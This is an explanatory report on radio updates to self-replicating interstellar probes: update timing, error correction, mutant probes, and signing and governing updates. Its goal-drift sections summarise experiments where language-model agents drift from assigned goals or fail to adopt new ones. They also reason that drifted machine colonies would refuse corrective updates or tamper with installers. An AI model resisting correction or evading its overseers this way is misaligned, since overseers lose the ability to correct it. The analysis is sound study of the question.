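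Updates can carry lessons from other colonies. In "Succession", the builders refine the probe's strategy in trillions of simulations, and a reader complained that nobody in the story ever runs an experiment. Ngo replied that the probes would almost certainly learn something from each new system, and that he should have included this in the story. Such lessons can even reach a destination before its probe does. If two probes leave together at 0.9999*c*, one for a galaxy 25 million light-years away and the other for a galaxy twice as far in the same direction, the nearer colony would have about 2,500 years to learn from its own landing and still send advice that reaches the farther galaxy before the second probe. It would also have to build a large enough transmitter in that time.

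Updates cannot improve the engine and shield the probe flies with, or save a seed that fails before it has built a receiver. Decisions the probe makes before the receiver works, such as which star to settle and where to put the first factories, may also be hard to reverse.

Early updates are also limited because home writes them without knowing what the probe has found. Hein and Baxter think the main challenge for the AI of a self-replicating probe is adapting the design to local resources, since asteroids, comets and planets differ in what they contain and how easy they are to mine. They suggest relying on processes that suit many materials, such as sintering, which fuses powdered rock by heating it. The products may be weaker than those of a specialised process. Because of the light lag, a colony that finds an unusual ore will usually do better to work out how to handle it than to ask home.

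A colony that can do this can also do its own research, so it needs updates less. Hein and Baxter describe a probe that writes new construction instructions as well as following old ones. They also cite a proof by the logician John Myhill that a machine can, in principle, build a successor that is better at proving theorems, and that each successor can do the same.

A fast probe has more time to compute in flight than home has during the update window. At 0.9999*c*, the probe's clock runs about 70 times slow, but a flight of 50 million light-years still lasts some 700,000 years on board, 140 times as long as the window. Home's advantage is that it can put far more power into research, more than 10²⁵ times as much if the probe runs on ten watts and home uses the full output of a star. The colony can close most of this gap once it controls a star of its own, so updates from home are most useful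 when the colony is young.

### How much is left to discover?

The argument for updates depends on research continuing to produce useful results after launch. Computing has advanced very fast. A reader of Centauri Dreams ran a calculation in 1982 that took a year on a $100,000 machine, and later owned a $400 home computer that could have done it in less than two hours.

Progress may not continue indefinitely. Once a civilisation reaches technological maturity, when it can build nearly everything that the laws of physics allow, it has few inventions left to send. One reader of "Succession" suspected that people would have solved everything they thought worth solving long before they left their home system, and so doubted that they would need to beam software to their colonies. Making a 30-gram replicator and launching it at 0.99*c* would already require solving a great many problems.

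The story is set close to technological maturity. When the human-descended civilisation meets the aliens, their technologies are almost identical, and they have only a handful of small improvements to trade. Ngo explained in the comments that he assumed almost all engineering problems had been solved, leaving questions about how minds and societies develop and what other civilisations might be like. So even a mature civilisation might have new strategies to send, though a colony could do without most of them while building its first power stations.

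More mature civilisations will probably launch faster probes. A young civilisation will still have a lot to learn, and its slow probes will have long update windows. A mature one will have little left to discover, and its fast probes will have short windows on short trips. Updates should therefore matter a great deal on the first interstellar missions and very little on fast trips between neighbouring stars. Flights between galaxies are harder to judge because the window is long but the sender may have finished its research.

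Ngo said that the value of updates would depend on how much a few thousand years of research would yield. He added that it would often be better to launch probes first and do the research later, when home's resources had fewer competing uses. That would leave more for home to discover after the launch, but the discoveries might come too late for the landing. The probe in "Succession" spends 100,000 years launching copies of itself, twenty times the 5,000-year window. If research had to wait until the launches ended, every probe from the first 95,000 years would land with no new discoveries to receive. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, by contrast, home finishes launching within hours and can spend the whole window on research.

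The two sides of this argument disagree mainly about when research flattens out. If research flattens out before launch, onboard memory is enough. If the rate of discovery instead halves every century after launch, home would make about 46% of its remaining discoveries within the 90-year window, less than 0.1% within the five-week window, and practically all of them within 5,000 years. If the rate halves only every million years, the 5,000-year window covers about a third of 1% of the remaining discoveries, and the 505,000-year window about 30%. A colony in another galaxy would get the most from its first update if research flattened out after launch but within a few thousand years. If research went on for much longer, the first update would contain only a small share of the discoveries still to come. Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth.

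### Leaving now or waiting for a faster ship

If a probe will be out of date when it arrives, its builders might do better to launch a more advanced one later. In A. E. van Vogt's story "Far Centaurus" (1944), travellers spend 500 years on the way to Alpha Centauri and find it already settled by people who left after them. Millis (2011) postulates in *Energy, Incessant Obsolescence, and the First Interstellar Missions* that whenever a probe leaves, a later one will get there sooner with more modern equipment.

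Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, showed that the waiting should eventually stop. If the journey takes τ₀ years with today's ship, and the best available speed doubles every *h* years, a traveller who waits *t* years before leaving will arrive after

*T* = *t* + τ₀ / 2^(*t*/*h*)

years in total. Waiting another year makes sense as long as it shortens the journey by more than a year. This stops being true when the journey takes *h*/ln 2 years, or about 1.44 doubling times, however far away the destination is.

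Kennedy's example is Barnard's Star, six light-years away, which a ship would take 12,000 years to reach at 150 km per second. If speeds double every century, the best plan, quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), is to leave after about 635 years and travel for 145. A passage quoted by Centauri Dreams describes a voyager who might decide to wait 690 years, until the trip takes only 100. That ship would be faster but would arrive ten years later. Kennedy ties this result to growth of 1.4% a year. Speeds growing at that rate would double in 50 years instead of 100, so the 1.4% probably refers to energy, which has to quadruple for the speed to double.

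Other growth rates give very different answers. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, compared the first steam locomotive, in 1804, with the Voyager 1 spacecraft and found that top speeds had doubled every 15 years on average. At that rate, travellers should leave as soon as the trip takes less than about 22 years. But a reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out that New Horizons, launched in 2006, will never be as fast as Voyager 1, launched in 1977. Millis found that the world's energy production grew by 1.9% a year between 1980 and 2007. If the energy available to ships grew as fast, speeds would double about every 74 years, and travellers should leave when the trip takes 107 years.

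No one can say how long such growth will last, either. Another reader of Centauri Dreams expected technology to be doubling every few weeks by 2030, and someone replied that the same kind of reasoning would make a granddaughter over ten feet tall before she was ten.

In a follow-up, Kennedy (2013) assumes that once voyagers leave, "their technological level will remain static". That assumption doesn't hold for a colony that can receive updates and build what they describe. The earlier paper suggests launching several ships, so that those who leave first can expect later ones to bring newer technology. With a receiver, the colony could have much of that technology years or decades before the ships arrived.

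In Heller's worked example, a probe that leaves for Alpha Centauri now at 4.3% of light speed arrives in year 100, while one that waits 33 years for better propulsion leaves at 19.6% and arrives in year 55. Without updates, the early probe would arrive with software 100 years old, and the later one with software 22 years old. With updates and working receivers, both could run software sent from home about four years earlier, so old software would no longer be a reason to delay the launch. Faster propulsion would still be a reason, because the early probe would arrive 45 years after the later one.

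The update window also limits how long it is worth waiting for a faster ship. No ship can travel faster than light, so a later launch can save at most *W* years of travel. A civilisation that can already fly 10 light-years at 0.99*c* should not wait more than five weeks. Over 50 million light-years, though, improving from 0.99*c* to 0.9999*c* saves 500,000 years, so a civilisation that wanted only to arrive as early as possible should be willing to wait almost that long.

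If a settlement spreads in short hops, the limit applies only to the first hop, because home can send better engine designs to the colonies that launch the later ones. Tipler's first hop covers 5 light-years at 0.05*c*, which takes 100 years, so even an engine that reached light speed would save no more than 95 years in a crossing that takes millions of years.

The senders may have a stronger reason to wait for a better seed. Freitas's factory would grow for 500 years before it built any probes. A seed that needed only 50 years would be worth waiting up to 450 years for, even if it flew no faster, unless the old factory could build a receiver early and receive the quicker method by radio.

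## Do stored instructions and goals drift as probes copy themselves and learn?

Besides bringing new knowledge, updates could repair a colony that has gone wrong. One cause is copying error, an unintended change in stored information from damage or faulty replication. Another is goal drift, a change in what an agent pursues, which can happen even if the agent's memory stays perfect. Engineers can make data errors extremely rare, but nobody knows how to ensure that an agent keeps the same goals for a million years.

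### Radiation damage in flight

Cosmic rays, mostly hydrogen and helium nuclei moving at close to the speed of light, hit a probe from every side. Hippke and colleagues estimate how many atoms they displace in a one-centimetre cube of memory. About 11 particles cross each square centimetre every second. More than 90% go straight through, and the rest start about 10⁸ cascades a year, in which one dislodged atom knocks others out of place. Each cascade moves fewer than 1,000 atoms, so fewer than 10¹¹ of the cube's 10²³ atoms move in a year. Over a million years, at most one atom in a million moves.

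Ten centimetres of polyethylene shielding stops only 30% of the particles, and stopping nearly all of them would take several metres. Hippke and colleagues would rather use the mass for error correction. The simplest method is to store several copies of every bit and take a majority vote. The table, calculated for this report, assumes a memory of 10²¹ bits (about a gram of DNA) in which each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong after a million years.

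| Copies of each bit | Chance that the vote goes wrong | Wrong bits out of 10²¹ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 10¹⁵ |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁹ |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁴ |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.035 |

Seven copies would weigh about eight grams as DNA, or 0.14 grams as isotopic diamond. A probe with spare power would need fewer if it compared its copies during the flight. If it corrected them every thousand years, five copies would leave only a 1% chance of even one wrong bit.

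These figures assume that errors are independent, but real ones are not, and Hippke and colleagues warn that damage comes in tunnels and clusters. Builders can store each bit's copies far apart so that one particle rarely hits two of them, but some accidents would still affect all the copies at once. If just one error in a million were of this kind, about 10⁹ bits would be wrong however many copies the probe carried. A crack through the whole memory would be an extreme case. Hippke and colleagues expect dust to perforate the shields and radiation to make the structure brittle, probably after more than a million years. DNA is less durable, with a half-life of 100,000 to a million years on a well-designed probe that makes no repairs.

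The radiation estimate holds only for slow probes. At 0.99*c*, the thin gas between galaxies hits the probe from the front as a beam of radiation. This gas contains roughly one hydrogen atom per four cubic metres, so over 50 million light-years about 10¹⁹ atoms would hit each square centimetre. If each did as much harm as a cosmic ray, about 1% of the atoms in the first centimetre of an unshielded memory would be knocked out of place. The data could still survive. If 1% of bits are wrong at random, an ideal error-correcting code can recover everything with about 10% more memory. Even so, the builders would do better to put something less valuable than the memory at the front.

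### Errors in the machinery

After landing, the colony has to copy its data repeatedly. Without error correction, copying can preserve a message only up to a certain length, and that limit shrinks as the error rate rises. *Extended error threshold mechanism in quasispecies theory via population dynamics* (2024) describes how errors build up in a longer message until it may lose its function, which biologists call an error catastrophe. A memory of 10²¹ bits would be far too long to copy without correction, but voting and better codes deal with this.

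In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Kowald (2016) argues that errors in self-copying probes will eventually stop any expansion. He starts from ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins. Ribosomes contain proteins themselves, so they build their own successors. If they make too many mistakes, each generation is less accurate than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins. Living cells normally stay above a critical accuracy, which keeps their error rate stable.

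A probe's cutters and welders are imprecise too, and they make the next generation's cutters and welders. Kowald points out that this decay happens "without a single bit being changed" in the computers. In his toy model, generation *n* works at a fraction

*S*(*n*) = *qⁿ*

of the original quality, and the time it needs to replicate is

*T*(*n*) = *k* / (*S*(*n*) − *S*_d)

where *S*_d is the quality at which replication fails. Kowald assumes that each generation loses 5% of its quality (*q* = 0.95), that replication fails at 10% of the original quality, and that the first replication takes 500 years, which sets *k*. With stars 5 light-years apart and probes flying at 0.01*c*, the first 100 light-years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take 114,000. The expansion never gets past 225 light-years, or 45 generations.

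Kowald accepts that builders could avoid this by working more accurately, but he thinks they would not bother, because quality control takes time and extra machinery. Builders who live for at most a few thousand years will care more about quick results from nearby stars than about probes that still work on the far side of the galaxy, so he concludes that the best design for them eventually breaks down.

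That reasoning does not fit a civilisation that wants to settle the whole galaxy. Crossing 100,000 light-years in 5-light-year steps takes 20,000 generations. In Kowald's model, the probes would get across only if each generation lost less than about 0.012% of its quality, so such a civilisation would have strong reason to make its copying that accurate. It could also use fewer generations. Armstrong and Sandberg recommend a high fan-out, in which each site launches a very large number of probes directly. Probes could then reach nearly every star within two or three generations of leaving home, and even a 5% loss per generation would leave 86% of the original quality after three.

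Counting launches leaves out the copying that happens on site, though. A 30-gram replicator would need about 83 doublings for its descendants to weigh as much as Mercury. At a 5% loss per doubling, the machines would fail after 45, before the colony could launch anything on that scale. So a high fan-out also depends on accurate machinery. But a civilisation that had already taken Mercury apart with machines that build machines would have solved this problem at home.

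Whether errors build up depends mainly on what each generation measures its new tools against. Errors accumulate as Kowald describes if a machine sets up new tools by comparing them with its own. But if it uses a standard that never wears out, such as the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, each generation can return to the accuracy specified in the blueprint. The colony then mainly has to keep its blueprint intact, which is much easier.

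### Mutants and predators

A mutant probe that still works but behaves differently could be worse than one that breaks. As Wiley recounts, Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that no prudent civilisation would build self-replicating probes, because a mutant might wipe out its makers, or escape the limits on its reproduction and turn all the matter in the galaxy into copies of itself. They were responding to Tipler, who had already admitted the danger in his original paper but thought that designers, unlike evolution, could build in limits on faulty reproduction.

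Wiley suggests that these restrictions could keep any mutant from ever functioning, and that a simple checksum might be enough. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file, and a changed file almost always gives a different one. A random change would get past a 256-bit checksum about once in 10⁷⁷ attempts.

Wiley also compares runaway probes with cancer. Exploring the galaxy takes about 100 billion replications, roughly one per star. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. Even if engineers did no better than biology, he says, the risk of a runaway probe in the whole galaxy would be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer. But a colony makes many copies of its machines on site. If each colony made 100,000 copies, the galaxy would have as many replications as a human body has cell divisions, and a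 single runaway could spread to other stars.

Cancer also shows how safeguards can fail. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, considers limiting the number of times a machine can replicate, an idea he takes from telomeres. These caps on chromosomes shorten each time a cell divides and stop human cells from dividing after about 50 divisions. Cancer cells get round this limit with an enzyme that rebuilds the caps, and Ellery finds that counters in machines would be vulnerable to similar runaway replication. Tumours also favour mutations that disable DNA repair, just as a fault in the machinery that checks a checksum makes the checksum useless.

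One answer is to have the parent, the offspring and a neighbouring machine each run the check. If each misses one fault in a million and they fail independently, all three will miss the same fault once in 10¹⁸ times. Even if all of a galaxy's 10¹⁶ replications were faulty, there would be only about a 1% chance that any faulty machine got through. As with memory, the danger is a failure that affects all the checkers at once, such as a shared design flaw.

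The checks also have to be part of the colony. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) discusses this for cellular automata, the grids of simple cells in which von Neumann designed a replicator. If the grid's rules sometimes fail, a designer could correct errors across the whole grid, but that would not show that the replicator itself can handle them. Von Neumann's design could withstand some mutations because he wanted to know how machines might evolve to do more complex tasks, as Freitas and Merkle explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). Builders who want faithful copies instead need a design in which almost any change stops the machine.

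In 2005, Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand proposed that mutants might prey on other probes and so slow the expansion. Wiley doubts that the predators could catch enough of them, because the original probes spread outwards at top speed and stop only to copy themselves, which the predators also have to do. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) repeats this argument. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) simulated both populations on a network of stars and found that large numbers of the original probes could survive.

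Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, think that the 2019 model left out something important. Foxes starve without rabbits, but a predatory probe can still mine asteroids. With *x* original probes and *y* mutants, their equations are

d*x*/d*t* = α*x* − β*xy* − *Bx*

d*y*/d*t* = δ*xy* − γ*y* + *Ay* + *Bx*

The original probes multiply at rate α, turn into mutants at rate *B*, and are preyed on by the mutants at a rate set by β. The mutants gain from this predation at a rate set by δ, multiply on raw materials at rate *A*, and die at rate γ. Because *A* is larger than γ, the mutants increase even without prey. Once the number of mutants, *y*, passes (α − *B*)/β, the originals are lost faster than they multiply, and they go extinct. This happens even if mutation occurs in only one burst.

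The mutants then spread about as fast as the originals would have. This hardly affects the debate about why we see no alien probes, since the galaxy still fills with machines. But it is a disaster for the home civilization, because the machines are no longer the ones it launched. These equations leave out distance, however, so they assume every mutant can reach every original. If Wiley is right about the chase, the originals would stay ahead at the frontier while mutants took over the settled systems behind them.

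Chen and colleagues also advise against a "kill" code that shuts a machine down when it no longer recognises the original probes as its own kind. If foraging is linked to self-recognition, one mutation could disrupt both and produce a mutant that feeds only on the originals, which might stop the population from growing exponentially. But their goal is to have as many probes as possible, and a takeover by mutants would meet it. A home civilisation that cares what its machines do should prefer that mutants never start working, even if the expansion is slower.

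### Why perfect copies can still change their goals

Wiley also expects an advanced probe to be at least as intelligent as a person and to notice if its offspring are dangerously abnormal. He proposes that if we cannot imagine a group of brilliant, wise humans becoming a galactic cancer, we should not expect it of probes either. But we can easily imagine wise humans changing their minds over a million years, or splitting into groups that disagree about their mission's purpose, even without copying errors.

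Learning can change a mind's goals. Two identical minds that settle different stars will have different experiences and may interpret the same instruction differently. For instance, a mind told to protect people has to decide which of the new beings around it count as people. Self-modification can also change goals. A mind that designs a more intelligent successor may misjudge what the successor will want, and error correction will then preserve the mistake exactly.

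Competition can change a population even if no single mind changes. Armstrong and Sandberg report the economist Robin Hanson's argument that colonies spreading in short hops will evolve towards rapid expansion, with no concern for saving resources. If one type of colony leaves 1% more offspring per generation than another, it is only 3% ahead after three generations, but after 700 it outnumbers the other by about a thousand to one. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that high fan-out keeps the number of generations small, so a single civilisation could plausibly keep its colonies' motives the same. This limits selection between colonies, but the minds within a colony can still learn and compete for millions of years after the last launch.

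The most drastic safeguard is to prevent learning. *To evolve or not to evolve*, a paper on self-replicating machines for the Moon, lists fixed neural weights among its precautions, along with error-correcting codes and a ban on transmissions between replicators. On the Moon, people could also withhold materials that the machines need, but Ellery notes that a kill switch based on central supplies would not work for an interstellar probe. A machine that cannot learn may fail to adapt to an unfamiliar asteroid, and colonies that cannot transmit cannot share what they find, though they could still receive messages from home.

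Some writers on the long-term future think advanced AI could keep a society's goals stable for millions or even trillions of years while still learning. A digital mind need not age, and its owners can store an exact copy. If it reads its goals from a separate file, error correction can protect the file while the rest of the mind learns. If its goals are spread through everything it knows, as human values seem to be, new experiences might shift them. In that case, the colony could store a copy of the original mind without those experiences, wake it occasionally to judge what the newer minds are doing, and reset it afterward so that judging doesn't change it.

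These writers argue that such stability is possible, not that it is likely or desirable. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* similarly lists AI-enforced institutions, space settlement, and lasting self-modification among developments with extremely persistent effects. Its author is not very confident that these developments will happen.

The scheme's main weakness is that the original mind and its successors may reason badly in the same way. If a mistaken argument convinces a successor that a new design would achieve their goal twice as well, it may also convince the original when it is woken. Adding more copies does not help, just as storing more copies of a bit does not protect against damage that hits them all. The colony could forbid any reasoning that might change its goals, but it could not then correct mistakes that were there at launch.

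### Experiments on goal drift

Researchers have begun to measure goal drift in AI agents over very short periods. Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. The instructions gave each agent a goal, such as making as much profit as possible, and later messages pressed it toward a conflicting one, such as cutting emissions. Every model drifted to some extent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept closely to its goal for up to 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, while GPT-4o mini drifted at every length tested. Agents were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones. They also drifted more after spending longer on an intermediate goal. A young colony would spend decades on such goals, including building mines and power stations.

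Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the simulation with newer models. Their drift score is 0 if all the money is in stocks that suit the goal and 1 if it is all in stocks that oppose it. The newer models hardly drifted over 30 steps across ten versions of the simulation. They then took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps, and could see its record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally kept drifting. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a harder version, GPT-4o mini had first pursued a temporary goal for 32 steps, and only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old stocks.

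A colony that installs a better mind from home would be in a similar position. The newer models drifted because of the record they inherited, since their weights had not changed. In another test, Menon and colleagues replaced an agent's goal after 15 steps but left its own record in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The reasoning version of Claude usually adopted it, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably. A colony may therefore need to give a new mind a clean history as well as the right instructions.

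Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini returned fully to its goal only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held. Results from a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the setting.

These experiments are weak evidence about drift over a million years. An agent has a 99% chance of keeping its goal that long only if its chance of drifting stays below about one in 100 million per year. Ten runs of 30 steps without any drift would show only that the chance is probably below 1% per step, even if every step counted as an independent test. The experiments are better evidence of how drift happens than of how often it happens, and newer models have already replaced the ones they used.

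### What an update can repair

If the colony's receiver works and its machines still accept corrections, home can repair copying errors with little data. Over 50 million light-years, the link with 100-metre mirrors would take about 80 billion years to resend the memory's 10²¹ bits, but under a second to send a 256-bit checksum that the colony could use to check whether its memory was intact. Home could also help correct the errors without knowing where they are. BCH codes, a standard family of error-correcting codes, need at most 70 extra bits per error for a memory of this size. Correcting the 10,000 errors left in the five-copy memory would therefore require at most 700,000 bits, which home could send in about half an hour.

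The probe could carry these extra bits itself with almost no added mass. Sending them is useful mainly because nothing that happened to the probe can have damaged them. The broadcast also gives every colony a common standard from outside its own line of descent, so colonies don't have to rely on copies of copies.

Goal drift is much harder to repair. The stored memory may be free of errors, in which case a checksum will not detect the drift. Home can resend the original mind, but the colony has to agree to run it and give it control. An agent whose goals have changed will usually have a reason to refuse, because returning to the old goals would interfere with the new ones. The colony might still accept the plans for better factories and engines, which would make it more powerful without correcting its goals.

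Repairs are more likely to work early, while the colony still shares its makers' goals. The builders could also let a simple component that cannot learn decide whether to install them, though the rest of the colony might eventually find a way around it. In either case, a repair helps only if the senders at home still hold the original goals.

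## Can home control its colonies through updates?

Engineers on Earth have already repaired a failing memory in interstellar space by radio. Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, stopped sending readable data on 14 November 2023. The fault was in the flight data subsystem, one of three onboard computers, which packages measurements for the transmitter. NASA's *Engineers Working to Resolve Issue With Voyager 1 Computer* reports that the transmitter was repeating one pattern of ones and zeros. The spacecraft still received and carried out commands, so the engineers tried restarting the computer, without success. Each command took 22.5 hours to arrive, so they had to wait 45 hours to learn its effect. They also had to study documents that their predecessors had written decades earlier to check whether a new command might have side effects.

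On 1 March 2024 they sent a command, which they called a "poke", to prompt the computer to try different sequences in its software and perhaps bypass a damaged section. The reply came on 3 March in a format the team did not recognise. An engineer at the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of large radio antennas, decoded it, and by 10 March the team knew that it contained the computer's entire memory (NASA, 2024). They had a readout from before the fault to compare it with. NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution* reports that about 3% of the memory was corrupt. The engineers suspected a single chip, which might have been hit by a high-energy particle or worn out after 46 years.

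The engineers could not repair the chip, and no other part of the memory had room for all its code. So they split the code into sections, stored these in different places, and corrected every reference to the old locations. On 18 April they moved the section that packages engineering data, and on 20 April they heard that it worked, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Voyager 1 Resumes Sending Engineering Updates to Earth*. A command on 19 May brought back two of the four science instruments immediately. NASA JPL's *Voyager 1 Returning Science Data From All Four Instruments*, dated 13 June 2024, reports that all four were returning usable data.

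The repair took 212 days, but the restart, the poke, the April move and the May command added only about a week of light lag in total. At Alpha Centauri the same four exchanges would take more than 30 years, and at 50 million light-years they would take 400 million years. A colony that far away has to diagnose its own faults, because home cannot try something, look at the result and try again.

Voyager 1 reached a distance of one light-day, or 25.9 billion kilometres, on 18 November 2026, according to NASA. The nearest star system is more than 1,500 times farther away. On 14 November the spacecraft had stopped sending data again, although Earth still receives its carrier signal, the radio wave that normally carries the data. NASA suspects the computer that formats the data and is looking for a link with a 48-hour gap in October, according to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One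 Light-Day Milestone*. *Light-day journey* (Foust, 2026) quotes the project manager, Suzanne Dodd, who expected data to return before long but warned that "we can't do anything fast". *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the team was still diagnosing the fault on 27 November.

The 2024 repair worked under conditions that home could not count on at a colony. NASA owned the spacecraft, and no rival was sending it commands. The computer had no goals of its own, so it could not resist the new code. Its software changed only when engineers changed it or a part failed, so the old readout was a reliable guide to what the memory should contain. A colony of intelligent machines might rewrite most of its software before a readout reached home. It might prefer its new software to the version home wanted to restore, and other senders might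 be transmitting different versions.

### When the update causes the damage

Viking Lander 1 had been working on Mars for six years when engineers lost contact with it during an update. By January 1982 three of its four batteries were failing, as Mudgway describes in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (1983). One of its two receivers also failed, and the other worked only through the main antenna. All contact therefore depended on a stored program that kept this antenna pointed at Earth and was meant to last until 1994. The engineers began sending the lander new software to charge the batteries better, and they lost contact after one of these transmissions in November 1982. The usual explanation is that the new software overwrote data that the antenna program needed.

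Four months of attempts to regain contact with Viking Lander 1 failed. It also had a program to transmit without commands from Earth, which would first have run on 5 May 1983, according to NASA JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983), but nobody heard from the lander again.

The Soviet probe Phobos 1 failed in 1988 because an upload was missing one character. Jatan.Space's *A brief history of space missions lost to human errors* explains that the error put the spacecraft into a test mode that turned off its steering thrusters. It could no longer point its solar panels at the Sun, and its battery ran down. The test mode was for use on Earth, and the builders should have removed it before launch. The loss therefore required two mistakes, one in the onboard memory and one in the update, and the operating system had no safeguard against either.

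Voyager 2 had better protection. On 21 July 2023, a series of commands accidentally turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth, and it could no longer send data home or receive normal commands. But its memory included an instruction to re-aim the antenna several times a year, and the next reset was due on 15 October. NASA JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023) reports that engineers regained contact before then, on 4 August, by "shouting" a correction from an antenna in Canberra.

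All these faulty commands came from the rightful sender. A colony that checked only where its updates came from would have installed every one.

### What a secure channel needs

Proving where an update came from is the easier part. To sign a message digitally, home uses a secret number, the private key, to compute a short tag for it. The probe carries a matching public key, which lets it check tags but not make them. If anyone changes a single bit of the message, the check fails. The public key takes almost no memory, and every probe can carry the same one, so home can sign one broadcast for all the colonies in a galaxy.

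The receiving telescope also provides some evidence of a beam's origin. By the standard diffraction formula, an X-ray telescope 100 metres wide could identify the star a beam came from even at 50 million light-years, but not who at that star sent it.

Longer keys make guessing hopeless, but nobody has proved that any public-key signature is secure without relying on unproved assumptions. Codebreakers might also have the whole update window, 505,000 years on the 0.99*c* flight between galaxies, to look for a flaw. Onboard memory could avoid this problem if home and the probe each stored the same long list of random numbers and used up 256 bits of it to authenticate each message. A forger would then have no realistic chance of success, however much computing power they had. One gram of DNA could store enough random numbers to authenticate a message every second for over 100 billion years. But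 any machine that can check such a tag can also make one, so a single rebellious machine with access to the list could forge orders from home to its neighbours.

Home also has to keep the private key safe. For a 99% chance that no one steals it, the risk of theft has to stay below about two in a million per year over 5,000 years, or about one in 50 million per year over 505,000 years. Home could split the key among nine custodians and require any five to sign together, which would protect against the loss or theft of up to four shares. The custodians would still need successors for longer than any known institution has lasted.

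Home can limit the damage by replacing its keys regularly, signing each new public key with the old private one. This works well for a colony that is already listening, but one that has not yet built its receiver remains vulnerable. Suppose home replaces key A with key B in year 100, and a thief steals A's private key in year 200. The thief can now sign a different replacement. A colony that starts listening later will receive two sequences of replacements, both beginning with the public key it has carried since launch. Home can prevent this only by destroying every copy of A's private key before anyone steals one.

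Updates also need an order. If each one has a number and a checksum of the one before it, a colony can reject older versions and detect missing ones. Otherwise an enemy could record a signed update with a known flaw and send it again centuries later. Even without an enemy, a colony could revert to old software by mistake, because software that home sends as cargo would arrive with a valid signature long after newer radio updates.

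Finally, the colony needs a rule for silence, since home may be extinct or its beam may be missing the telescope. If home's authority never expires, anyone who finds the private key after home is gone can control the colonies. If it expires after a thousand years of silence, anyone who can destroy or jam the transmitter for that long can end home's control. The colony also needs a rule for contradictory messages. If two different updates arrive with the same number and valid signatures, either someone has stolen the key or home has split into factions, and the colony can't tell which update to trust. It could reject both and keep the last version before the split, but then a thief could block all further repairs by sending one contradictory message.

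### Would updates keep colonies in step?

One reader of "Succession" hoped the telescope would keep probes in step with their makers. It could do that for a colony that wants to stay in step. *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy*, a 2026 essay in The Space Review, describes the couriers who carried news of the new moon from Jerusalem to distant communities. The news arrived late, and people made do with approximate dates. Presumably they made the effort because they wanted to share a calendar. Colonies that wanted to share home's goals could use its broadcasts in the same way.

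Home has little power to punish a colony that refuses an update. If the colony is ten light-years away, home learns of the refusal ten years later, and a fleet that leaves at once at 0.99*c* takes about another ten years to arrive. If the colony's industry doubles every year, it will be about a million times larger by then. At 50 million light-years, the fleet would arrive about 100 million years after the refusal. Home could threaten to stop sending useful inventions, but news of each refusal would have to cross the same distance before home knew which colonies to cut off.

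Home can still arrange for the colony to obey by equipping it before launch with a simple installer that cannot learn and accepts any signed update. Home's control then comes from onboard memory and lasts only as long as the colony does not tamper with the installer.

Writers on interstellar government also doubt that home could rule directly. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, starts from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the only codified international law on sovereignty in space. Under the treaty, states may not claim territory in space, but they keep jurisdiction over the objects they launch and must provide "authorization and continuing supervision" for their private companies' missions. He finds it unclear what continuing supervision would mean across interstellar distances. A self-replicating probe makes the question harder, because home launched the original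 but not the copies it built from local rock. The treaty also lets states inspect each other's installations, but sending an inspector to another star may be infeasible. On a strict reading, the treaty bans weapons beyond Earth orbit, which would also rule out the punitive fleet.

Haqq-Misra tests any proposed government against the treaty, political precedent and physical limits. From the histories of the Antarctic, the deep seabed and the failed Moon Agreement, he infers that states will resist handing power to a new space authority and that new treaties will attract too few spacefaring states to matter. He treats both inferences as working hypotheses. The physical limits are firmer and concern the ability to run infrastructure without help and to manage a project across generations. He concludes that communication delays may inevitably require some local autonomy in decisions. This conclusion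 is cautious for colonies around the nearest stars, and it understates how much autonomy colonies in other galaxies would need.

The Space Review essay goes further, arguing that jurisdiction "begins to decay with distance" and that a civilisation spread across space will have many centres long before it has any unity. Power would pass to whoever runs the relays, fuel depots, insurance and docking queues, and embargoes might rely on expired access keys instead of naval patrols. Its models include the Hanseatic League, a network of medieval trading cities, and the chartered companies that governed territory overseas.

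These are analogies rather than evidence, and the essay is about the Solar System, where a signal takes 4 to 24 minutes to reach Mars. Losing docking rights or insurance would hurt a Martian settlement, but a colony that makes everything it needs from asteroids does not need a port, and one that can write its own software can replace an expired key. Even the chartered companies depended on trade with home, and ships could bring them new orders within months. The Space Review is more useful on what the disputes would be about, including whose code runs, whose clock is used and whose version of events is accepted when records are compared.

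### Updates can export home's mistakes

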